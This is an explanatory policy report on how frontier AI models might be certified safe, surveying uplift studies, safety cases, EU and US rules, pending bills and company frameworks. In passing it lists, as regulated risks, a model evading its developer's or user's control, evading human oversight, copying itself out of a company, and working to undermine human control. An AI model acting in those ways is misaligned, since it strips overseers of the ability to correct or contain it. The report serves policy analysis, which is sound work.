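# Scope and cost of safety certification for frontier AI models

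## What does it mean to certify a frontier AI model as safe?

Safety certification of a frontier AI model is a formal finding by an authorized body that the model or its developer meets a stated set of safety requirements. Aircraft and medicines already go through a similar process. In the United States, a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of plane until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has checked the design against a long list of written requirements, and a drug company needs comparable approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The idea is newer for AI, and much of the debate is about which requirements to include and what a developer must do to show that it meets each one.

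A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, but definitions differ on where the boundary lies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to highly capable models that "could" have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It uses "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary by performance, including models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Lawmakers often use the amount of computing power that went into training, which the developer knows in advance. The definition determines which models need certifying. A one-year rule stops covering models once they fall far enough behind, while a fixed computing threshold misses models that reach the same ability with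 less computing power because training methods have improved.

In this report, a safety property is a statement about a model or its safeguards that the developer must show is true. An evaluation is a test or study that produces evidence about whether a safety property is true.

### Disclosure, audit and licence

Developers already publish a good deal about safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is typical, a long document of test results with the company's own interpretation of them. This is disclosure, and nobody outside the company has to agree with it. Brundage and colleagues argue that disclosure alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, others take an expert to interpret, and companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves.

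Under one proposal, called frontier AI auditing, outside experts would verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against the relevant standards, using deep but secure access to non-public information. The audit would cover the whole company, because tests on one model miss the systems used only inside the firm, the state of its information security and the way its executives make launch decisions. The auditor would also report how far to trust the findings, on a scale of four assurance levels. Level 1, which the proposal equates with the best current practice, relies heavily on information the company provides. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

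A licence is legal permission to train or release a model. Certification can exist without one. Anderljung and colleagues list voluntary certification as one form of self-regulation industry could adopt, and licensing as one power a government might take. When the law makes permission depend on the certificate, as it does for aircraft, the certificate also serves as a licence.

### Five kinds of safety property

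A limit on capability concerns what a model can do when someone pushes it to do its best. OpenAI sets such limits in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by, for example, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A regulator could require models to stay below that level, but under OpenAI's policy, reaching it triggers further requirements and does not by itself ban anything. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in 2026 and that the company released it with tighter restrictions.

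A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approving AI models the way aircraft are approved. In one of its examples, a certifier might require a web-browsing model to reliably obey robots.txt, a file in which website owners specify which pages automated visitors may open. Propensity results are specific to the version of the test that produced them. OpenAI (2026) amended Astra's system card in September of that year to add the model's results on updated versions of some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

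The strength of safeguards starts to matter once a model exceeds a capability limit. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to a malicious actor, meaning that someone developing a biological weapon, for example, could do significantly better with the model than without it. Wider access to Fable 5 therefore depends partly on classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous use, and certification has to show that the classifiers work. The certificate's exact scope also matters. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, so a certificate based on Fable 5.1's safeguards would not cover Mythos 5.1.

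Classifiers don't help if a thief copies the model's weights, the file of numbers that determines its behaviour, and runs the copy elsewhere. The security of the model's files is therefore a separate property to certify. *Certified Safe* suggests grading data centres by the attackers they can withstand, up to the cyber agencies of hostile states, and allowing the most capable models only in the most secure ones. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training.

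Requirements can also cover the developer's procedures, such as how often it tests during training, who can stop a launch, and whether it reports incidents. An inspector can check these fairly easily, but they limit harm only indirectly, so a company can follow every procedure and still release a model that helps somebody build a weapon.

### One requirement, from claim to verdict

The requirement that a model "does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon" is not testable as written, because a tester has to know who counts as a novice, what the help is measured against and how much of it is material. OpenAI's similar threshold, for models that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", has the same problem.

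*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines the novice, the baseline and the scenario before any plans are graded. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A biology novice has passed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology but has not finished a degree in the field. The baseline is ordinary internet search, and the scenario must aim at 100 casualties or more. One group planned an attack with the model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from graded its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Help counted as material if the improvement was both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

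Under that rule, the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, so the model would have passed on biology. But the model gave expert-level instruction in all four weapon types by another of the study's measures, so it could have failed if the requirement had been "does not give expert-level instruction".

Building a weapon also takes more than a written plan. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. The participants worked alone on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and the other half had the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).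 The AI group got further on most of the intermediate steps. Because only nine people finished, the trial cannot rule out as much as a 2.6-fold increase in a novice's chance of finishing with AI.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. This result and the laboratory result can both be right, because the computer tasks measure whether a model supplies knowledge, while the laboratory study measures whether people can use that knowledge in practical work. The laboratory study is closer to the requirement, though its models date from mid-2025 and newer ones are considerably stronger.

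Developers have drawn opposite conclusions from such ambiguous evidence. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its ChatGPT agent crossed the threshold but applied the matching safeguards. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic science background. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from Beam or from an existing model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant and the data included a large outlier, yet Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it was too small to detect an effect. Reflection did treat the trial as only one input to its release decision, and it has started laboratory trials for more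 capable models.

For the strongest models, the dispute has shifted from known chemical and biological weapons to novel ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as capable of helping with known weapons of these kinds, but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones. The company said this second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the public evidence for the same verdict on Mythos 5.1. It found that most of the evidence depended on exercises in which people probed the model and it failed to supply strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. For the less capable Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the uplift to people who lack the ability to make such weapons to be "limited". Trial results alone don't determine whether uplift is "limited", so someone has to argue for that description.

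Engineers define a safety case as a structured, written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). They keep it up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides safety cases for AI into claims, arguments and evidence.

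For the novice requirement, the main claim is the requirement itself. One way to support it is an "inability" argument that the model cannot give material help even to someone who tries hard to get it. The laboratory trial would be evidence for that. Another way is to concede that the model can help but argue that safeguards stop novices from getting that help, which requires evidence about classifiers and the security of the weights. Writing down the steps of an argument shows where it is weak. A developer that cites a trial of mid-2025 models in the case for a 2026 model must also show that the new model is no more helpful than the old ones. After Anthropic's finding on Fable 5, few frontier developers could comfortably do so.

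### The approval scheme in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* describes what a regulator would do with such arguments. It proposes approval regulation, under which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would run the process, which borrows heavily from the FAA and has five phases, with a gate between consecutive phases.

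1. Ideation. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Only projects above 10^26 arithmetic operations, a figure from a 2023 US executive order, go further.
2. Before Training. The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the schedule, the safety measures and the security of the site, and predicts how capable the model will be at successive checkpoints.
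3. Training. The regulator compares each checkpoint with the predictions and can pause the run if the model races ahead of them. Meanwhile the two sides write the Certification Basis, which is the list of requirements, and a plan of experiments to meet each one.
4. Compliance Showing and Finding. The developer runs the experiments and argues from the results to the requirements. The regulator, with full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests and decides.
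5. Post-Deployment. Evaluations, incident reports and inspections continue for as long as the model is in use.

Certifying a frontier AI model as safe means approving it for a stated setting. If the developer cannot meet a requirement, it may change the model, which requires repeating a large sample of the tests. It may instead narrow the planned use until the requirement no longer applies.

*Certified Safe* names five major difficulties. A firm may use a model that nobody approved, perhaps quietly and only inside the company. The list of requirements may be impossible to write well, and some requirements may have no reliable experiments to test them. The computing threshold may stop separating risky models from harmless ones as training becomes more efficient. The process may also slow American developers enough to cost the country its lead. This delay looks like a bigger worry now than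 in 2024, because the proposal assumed a new generation of models every year or two, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 came out less than three months after the one for Mythos 5.

*Certified Safe* calls the list of safety requirements perhaps the most threatening challenge. Each requirement should be demonstrable, meaning that a test exists that reliably distinguishes compliance from violation. Each should also be specific, like the FAA rule that emergency lights must last at least 10 minutes after a landing. Together they should be comprehensive, so that a model that meets them all is ready for release. These demands conflict, because highly specific items can miss something important while giving an illusion of safety, and broad principles are hard to test. *Certified Safe* proposes that early lists lean towards principles while regulators gain experience. It offers no list of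 its own, and notes in a footnote that a sufficient one would probably be longer than the paper itself.

Regulators can manage a long list of safety conditions. The FAA's rules for transport aeroplanes contain thousands, and the agency applies them routinely. One condition gives cabin crew an emergency way into the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated, and it exists because someone foresaw that failure. Regulators have little experience of large AI accidents to help them foresee others. They may also assume that the worst future harm will resemble the worst so far, an error that *Certified Safe* calls the Lucretius problem. Even a list that names every separate danger may not ensure safety, because failures can combine in ways that no single item covers. Experience will help regulators find missing items more than it will help them anticipate these combinations.

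A rule-maker who requires certification has to choose how many properties to require, how to word each one, and how much evidence is enough. Increasing breadth, the share of required properties that are tested at all, leaves less expert time before launch for depth, the strength of the evidence for each. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks and 153 people to test one property. If a requirement is worded loosely, a developer can pick the test it expects to pass, but tight wording can exclude the real danger. The standard of evidence determines whether false certification (passing a model that violates at least one requirement) or false failure (stopping a model that meets them all) will be more common.

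## How many safety properties do rules ask for today?

Most of the rules that now apply to frontier developers in Europe and the United States name about four dangers. Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control appear on nearly every list, and the fourth varies. None of these rules sets a pass mark a model must meet before release. The European rules require developers to reach a conclusion about each danger, while the American state laws require them to publish a policy and follow it. Stricter rules exist only as bills in Congress. Four is a rough count, because a single line in a statute can contain several separate claims about a model.

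### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts safety duties on companies that offer the largest general-purpose models in Europe. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, gives the threshold as 10^25 arithmetic operations of training, a tenth of the figure in American laws. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, can grant a waiver. The Act is general, and a voluntary Code of Practice spells out one way to comply with it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance by other adequate means and can expect more requests for information and model access. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and enforcement is due to start a year later.

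The Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- CBRN weapons
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over the model

These four are a minimum. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a developer must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. To find them, the developer examines the model's capabilities and its propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. The developer also examines the model's affordances, which are what its environment lets it do, for instance through the tools it can use.

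An appendix to the chapter lists about 22 capabilities and propensities to consider. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the capabilities include offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight, and the propensities include lawlessness, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. The appendix is not exhaustive, so a developer that finds another danger has to add it.

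After identifying a risk, the developer analyses it and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the analysis until, according to CSET, the model reaches an acceptable level on all the identified risks. Among the rules now in force, this process comes closest to requiring developers to show safety properties one by one. But each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so one company could release a model that another would have to hold back under its own criteria. Developers are also fairly free to choose their tests. In the chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI), signatories recognise that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge".

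The Code sets firmer conditions for testing. Evaluators should have documentation, computing power, staff and adequate access to the model, which can include a version with few safeguards. Kodama and Chen report a recommended minimum of 20 business days with the model before release. That is four weeks, half the time Hong and colleagues spent on their laboratory trial of one biological risk. The developer should also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

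The AI Office does not approve models in advance. If a serious problem emerges later, the AI Act allows the Commission to make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. By Kodama and Chen's count, these companies must assess and manage four groups of risk. Three have counterparts among Europe's four: CBRN weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks that a model carries out autonomously. The fourth is AI systems that commit murder, assault, extortion or theft on their own, whereas Europe's fourth is harmful manipulation.

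SB 53 sets no maximum level for any of these risks, but it requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and protects its model weights. The framework then becomes legally binding on the developer, which the state can fine up to $1 million for each violation. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, one fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Developers also have a reason to write vague frameworks, since the state can only punish them for breaking promises they made.

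New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is very similar to California's law. It requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Both states define catastrophic risk by the harm that a "single incident" could cause. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal texts from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a research group, highlights this detail. Under that definition, a model that helped thousands of criminals steal small sums might not pose a catastrophic risk, even if the total damage were enormous.

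Illinois's SB 315 is similar to these laws but adds annual audits. The audits change who checks the developer's work but do not expand the list of dangers covered.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around this approach, in which developers write, publish and implement safety frameworks. It appeals to legislators partly because they can require a policy now without knowing which tests work. But because they leave the policy's content to the companies, they don't know how much safety they have required.

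### Federal orders and pledges

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, addresses only one danger, the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking these capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for that determination, and they can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Their participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence.

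The order therefore names one risk, but the benchmark is classified, so the public cannot tell how many properties it measures. The benchmark also has no failing score. A model that does well on it becomes "covered", which can lead to government access and joint decisions about who gets the model early. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

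The government has been more forceful in practice than the order suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a standoff over export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ended when the administration lifted the controls around the start of July. So federal officials can hold up a model without a licensing law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further and treats approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. If this is right, American developers already face a release test whose requirements are not public.

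On September 29, six companies signed a second voluntary scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a one-page document with several layers of controls and audits. The companies agree to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use. They also agree to stop models from breaking into computer systems or accessing systems meant to be off limits. The president described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

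CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. This deadline comes from the Accord, a voluntary agreement that other developers have not signed, and not from any bill in Congress. Hashim and colleagues reported in December that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, had set the deadline for frontier developers. Their date is correct, but the duty applies only to companies that signed the Accord. The same six companies have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so an auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against.

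### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would go beyond voluntary review. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who does the testing and whether a developer needs approval.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and in November Trahan published a summary of a revision that would preserve stronger state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted on November 29 that the revision's full text had not been released. The revision contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

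The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to publish a framework and hire a third party each year to audit whether it complies. The framework would have to cover nine matters, including the developer's risk thresholds, how it decides whether to release a model, and how it protects the weights. The developer would choose the thresholds, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

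Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. An auditor under the bill only has to check whether the company follows its framework, while an IVO would have to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they mitigate catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test includes the probability and size of both the benefits and the risk, but the bill doesn't explain how to measure them.

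An applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and Commerce would decide whether they were adequate. Two IVOs could therefore test for different properties, and a developer might choose the easier one. As a remedy, the bill would require Commerce to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified fell short of the acceptable level, unless the IVO had already identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives IVOs a reason to be strict, though the penalty applies only after somebody has discovered the failure.

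An unfavourable IVO assessment would not by itself stop a release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, also from July, describes a separate emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding.

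Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, and it relies on independent verification organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

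The SAFE draft would also allow a kind of requirement that no other rule here contains. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A developer would then have to provide evidence about the pace of its whole programme, which tests on one finished model could not supply.

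The government would write the SAFE standards after the bill passed, so nobody can yet say how many properties they would contain. Emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. At the pace of Anthropic's recent Mythos releases, a company could put out six more models before the standards applied.

None of the three bills was law in early December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing on FRONTIER and a possible December floor vote on a combined AI package.

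### The companies' own lists

The state laws require developers to follow their own frameworks, so the categories in those frameworks largely determine what a company tests. The three leading American developers have chosen different categories.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a secondary group for further research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment (here, a model working to undermine human control). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones and also covers automated research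 and sabotage by the model.

All three companies track the automation of AI research, which neither the EU nor California names among its four main risks. The law is broader in other areas. California's list includes radiological weapons, which OpenAI placed in its secondary group. Only Google DeepMind has a category for manipulation, although every signatory of the EU Code must assess that risk.

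A company can also change its list. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let a developer make a major change to its framework if it published a justification within 30 days. The Commerce Department's minimum requirements would limit how much the developer could remove.

### The rules side by side

| Regime | Risks named | Who is covered | Who judges | Can government block release? | What must the developer do? |
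|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (in force, optional route to compliance) | 4, plus others the developer finds | Signatories with models above 10^25 operations | Developer and outside evaluators, under the AI Office | Not in advance; the Commission can restrict or recall | Show that each risk is acceptable, by its own criteria |
| California SB 53 (law) | 4 | Developers at 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Developer | No; fines | Describe its policy and follow it |
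| New York RAISE Act (law from January 2027) | Much the same 4 | Similar to California | Developer | No; fines | Describe its policy in more detail and follow it |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Catastrophic risks | Frontier developers | Developer, with annual audits | No licence needed | Follow its policy and undergo audits |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | 1 (cyber) | Developers that opt in | NSA director | Not under the order | Nothing compulsory |
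| White House Accord (voluntary) | Cyber, biological, chemical, unintended access | 6 signatories | Company and its auditor | No | Keep its pledge |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | 4 | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Auditor; licensed verifier for the largest | Yes, by emergency order | Follow its policy; the largest must also satisfy a verifier |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Left to the evaluation regime | Developers of advanced models | Regulator, using independent verifiers | Yes | Obtain approval before release |
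| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Left to government standards | Frontier developers, including internal use | Government evaluators | Yes | Meet government standards |

### One definition, several totals

The numbers in the second column depend on how finely one divides the text. The definition of catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, shows how far the total can move. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident. The bill then gives three numbered ways in which this could happen:

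1. The model provides help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
2. The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill numbers three risks, but the count depends on how the dangers are grouped. Kodama and Chen divide California's very similar definition into four, because they separate cyberattacks from the other crimes. A tester who needs a separate experiment for each danger would count twelve in the federal bill: five kinds of weapon, one kind of autonomous attack, four crimes, and two parties whose control the model might evade.

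How finely a rule divides its safety properties can change the verdict. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. That result would count as one failure under a rule with a single CBRN property, but as one failure and three passes under a rule with a property for each weapon type. The finer division shows the developer which safeguards need work, but it requires enough evidence to support four conclusions.

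The EU Code produces an even wider range. It specifies four risks, lists about 22 capabilities and propensities in its appendix, and contains ten commitments, most of which break down into several measures with their own conditions. The security commitment alone covers outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and a model that copies itself out of the company. Incident reporting has four deadlines, from two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories must also remind their workers of the whistleblower policy every year.

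The larger totals are a poor measure of how much a developer has to prove about its model. A whistleblower reminder, for example, is a duty on the company and not a property of the model. The 22 capabilities and propensities do concern the model, but they are sources of risk to consider. A signatory has to assess how much its model's offensive cyber skills add to the risk of cyberattacks and decide whether that risk is acceptable, but it does not have to show that the model lacks those skills.

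For certification, it is more useful to count the separate judgements that can each stop a release. The EU Code has at least four, one for each specified risk, and more if the developer identifies other risks. California's statute has none of its own, but a developer's framework may create some. An IVO under the July FRONTIER text would make a single overall comparison of benefits and catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a weak result on cyberattacks. The EU Code is stricter because a model has to reach an acceptable level on every identified risk.

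### Showing a property or following a policy

No American or European rule in force requires a developer to show a government, before release, that its model meets a safety standard the government wrote. California, New York and Illinois require a developer to describe its policy and follow it, and Illinois also requires audits. The EU Code requires the developer to show that risks are acceptable, but lets the developer set the standard. Only MONITOR and SAFE would, in every case, make release depend on meeting a standard set by someone other than the developer.

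The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a large developer runs a small trial of biological uplift, as Reflection did, and the result is too noisy to settle the question. In California it can release the model if its own framework treats an inconclusive result as good enough. Under the EU Code it has to argue that the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge the argument. Under MONITOR it would have to wait until the regulator approved the model.

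Under the July FRONTIER text, a model whose safety was in doubt would stay on the market unless the government acted. Even if the developer's IVO found the evidence inadequate, only an emergency order could halt the release. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing on it. The government would then need good evidence of danger, and it might have only the same inconclusive trial.

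## How is a capability requirement written?

A capability requirement attaches a consequence to something a model can do. The requirement "The model must not be able to carry out serious cyberattacks" is incomplete, because one developer could satisfy it with an afternoon of automated tests while another hired professional hackers for a month. Whoever writes the rule has to specify which attacks count, how well the model must perform them, how hard a tester must try to make it succeed, and what happens if it succeeds.

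### Trigger, ceiling and floor

A trigger is a threshold that brings duties into force, such as the EU's figure of 10^25 operations. A developer that exceeds that figure has broken no rule, but it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. A ceiling is a level that the developer must show the model stays below. A floor is a level of competence or reliability that the model or its safeguards must reach. The FAA's requirement for ten minutes of emergency lighting is a floor of this kind in aviation.

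One successful attack can be enough to prove that a model exceeds a ceiling. Proving that it stays under one is much harder, because a failed attack may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. Floors usually need a success rate. For example, OpenAI ran Astra on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. With a floor of 90%, Astra would pass and Sol would fail, but an attacker who can keep trying could still exploit the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse.

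The role also affects how a developer might cheat. Weak testing helps a developer appear to stay under a ceiling, while training on the test questions helps it appear to reach a floor. A trigger gives the developer a reason to stop just short of it.

Company thresholds often trigger a requirement for safeguards, although they look like limits on capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at Critical the same condition applies during development. The framework allows a model to have the capability, but a minimum standard for safeguards can stop its release, and OpenAI decides when that standard is met.

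True ceilings are rare. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes one, calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", but it gives no figure.

### Five forms of wording

| Form | What someone measures | Who can check it | How it ages | How to game it | How sure a developer can be of its duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
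| Training compute | Operations used in training | Regulators and computing providers, from records | Badly, as training gets more efficient | Stay just under, or move work into stages that don't count | Very, before training starts |
| Benchmark score | Share of fixed tasks solved | Anyone with the test and the model | Within months | Train on the answers, or hold the model back | Fairly, but only after training |
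| Described level of ability | Whether the model fits a description | Experts with good access | Slowly, until the threat changes | Read vague words narrowly | Not very, near the line |
| Uplift over a baseline | How much better people do with the model | Teams that can run human trials | With the baseline | Pick a strong baseline or a tiny trial | Not very, until a trial ends |
| Expected harm | Estimated probability and size of harm | Reviewers can check only the assumptions | The limit lasts, the estimates don't | Pick convenient assumptions | Hardly at all |

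#### Training compute

Developers can estimate training compute in two ways. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their top speed they achieved. The other starts from the model. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations and stays under the EU's figure. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10^25 and go over. Nobody believes that the extra two trillion tokens make a model dangerous, so the number works better as a screen than as a measure of risk.

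Training compute is known in advance, and it has other advantages as a screen. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that a company supplying the chips could verify the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so the rule applies to the companies with the most money. The study rates compute as the best available proxy for capability before deployment.

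Training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability, though, because models now gain much of their ability outside the initial training run, for example by reasoning for longer when they answer or by learning from data that other models wrote. Erben and colleagues recommend counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. Otherwise, a developer could train a small model on a large model's output and report only the small model's compute. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) makes the related point that cheap work after training can change what a model can do without pushing it over the compute threshold.

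A fixed compute threshold misses efficiently trained models, and it also covers more ordinary models each year as computing gets cheaper. Erben and colleagues would therefore use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of tracking a particular ability. That keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it means raising the threshold over time, and the thirtieth most advanced model a few years from now may well be more dangerous than the most advanced model today.

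Under the AI Act, a model above the EU's compute threshold is also only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act provides for updates as technology develops. Even so, a compute threshold is the form of requirement that gives developers the most certainty. The main doubt is over timing, and the study proposes that a developer notify the authorities when it commits resources to the main training run. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

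#### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, so anyone with the test and the model can repeat the measurement. But scores change quickly. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If a legislature had set a limit of 50% in August, a model would have exceeded it by November, which is sooner than most bills get a hearing.

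A benchmark stops being informative once models reach the top of its scale. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A percentage score would not have recorded those discoveries, because the test was built from known flaws.

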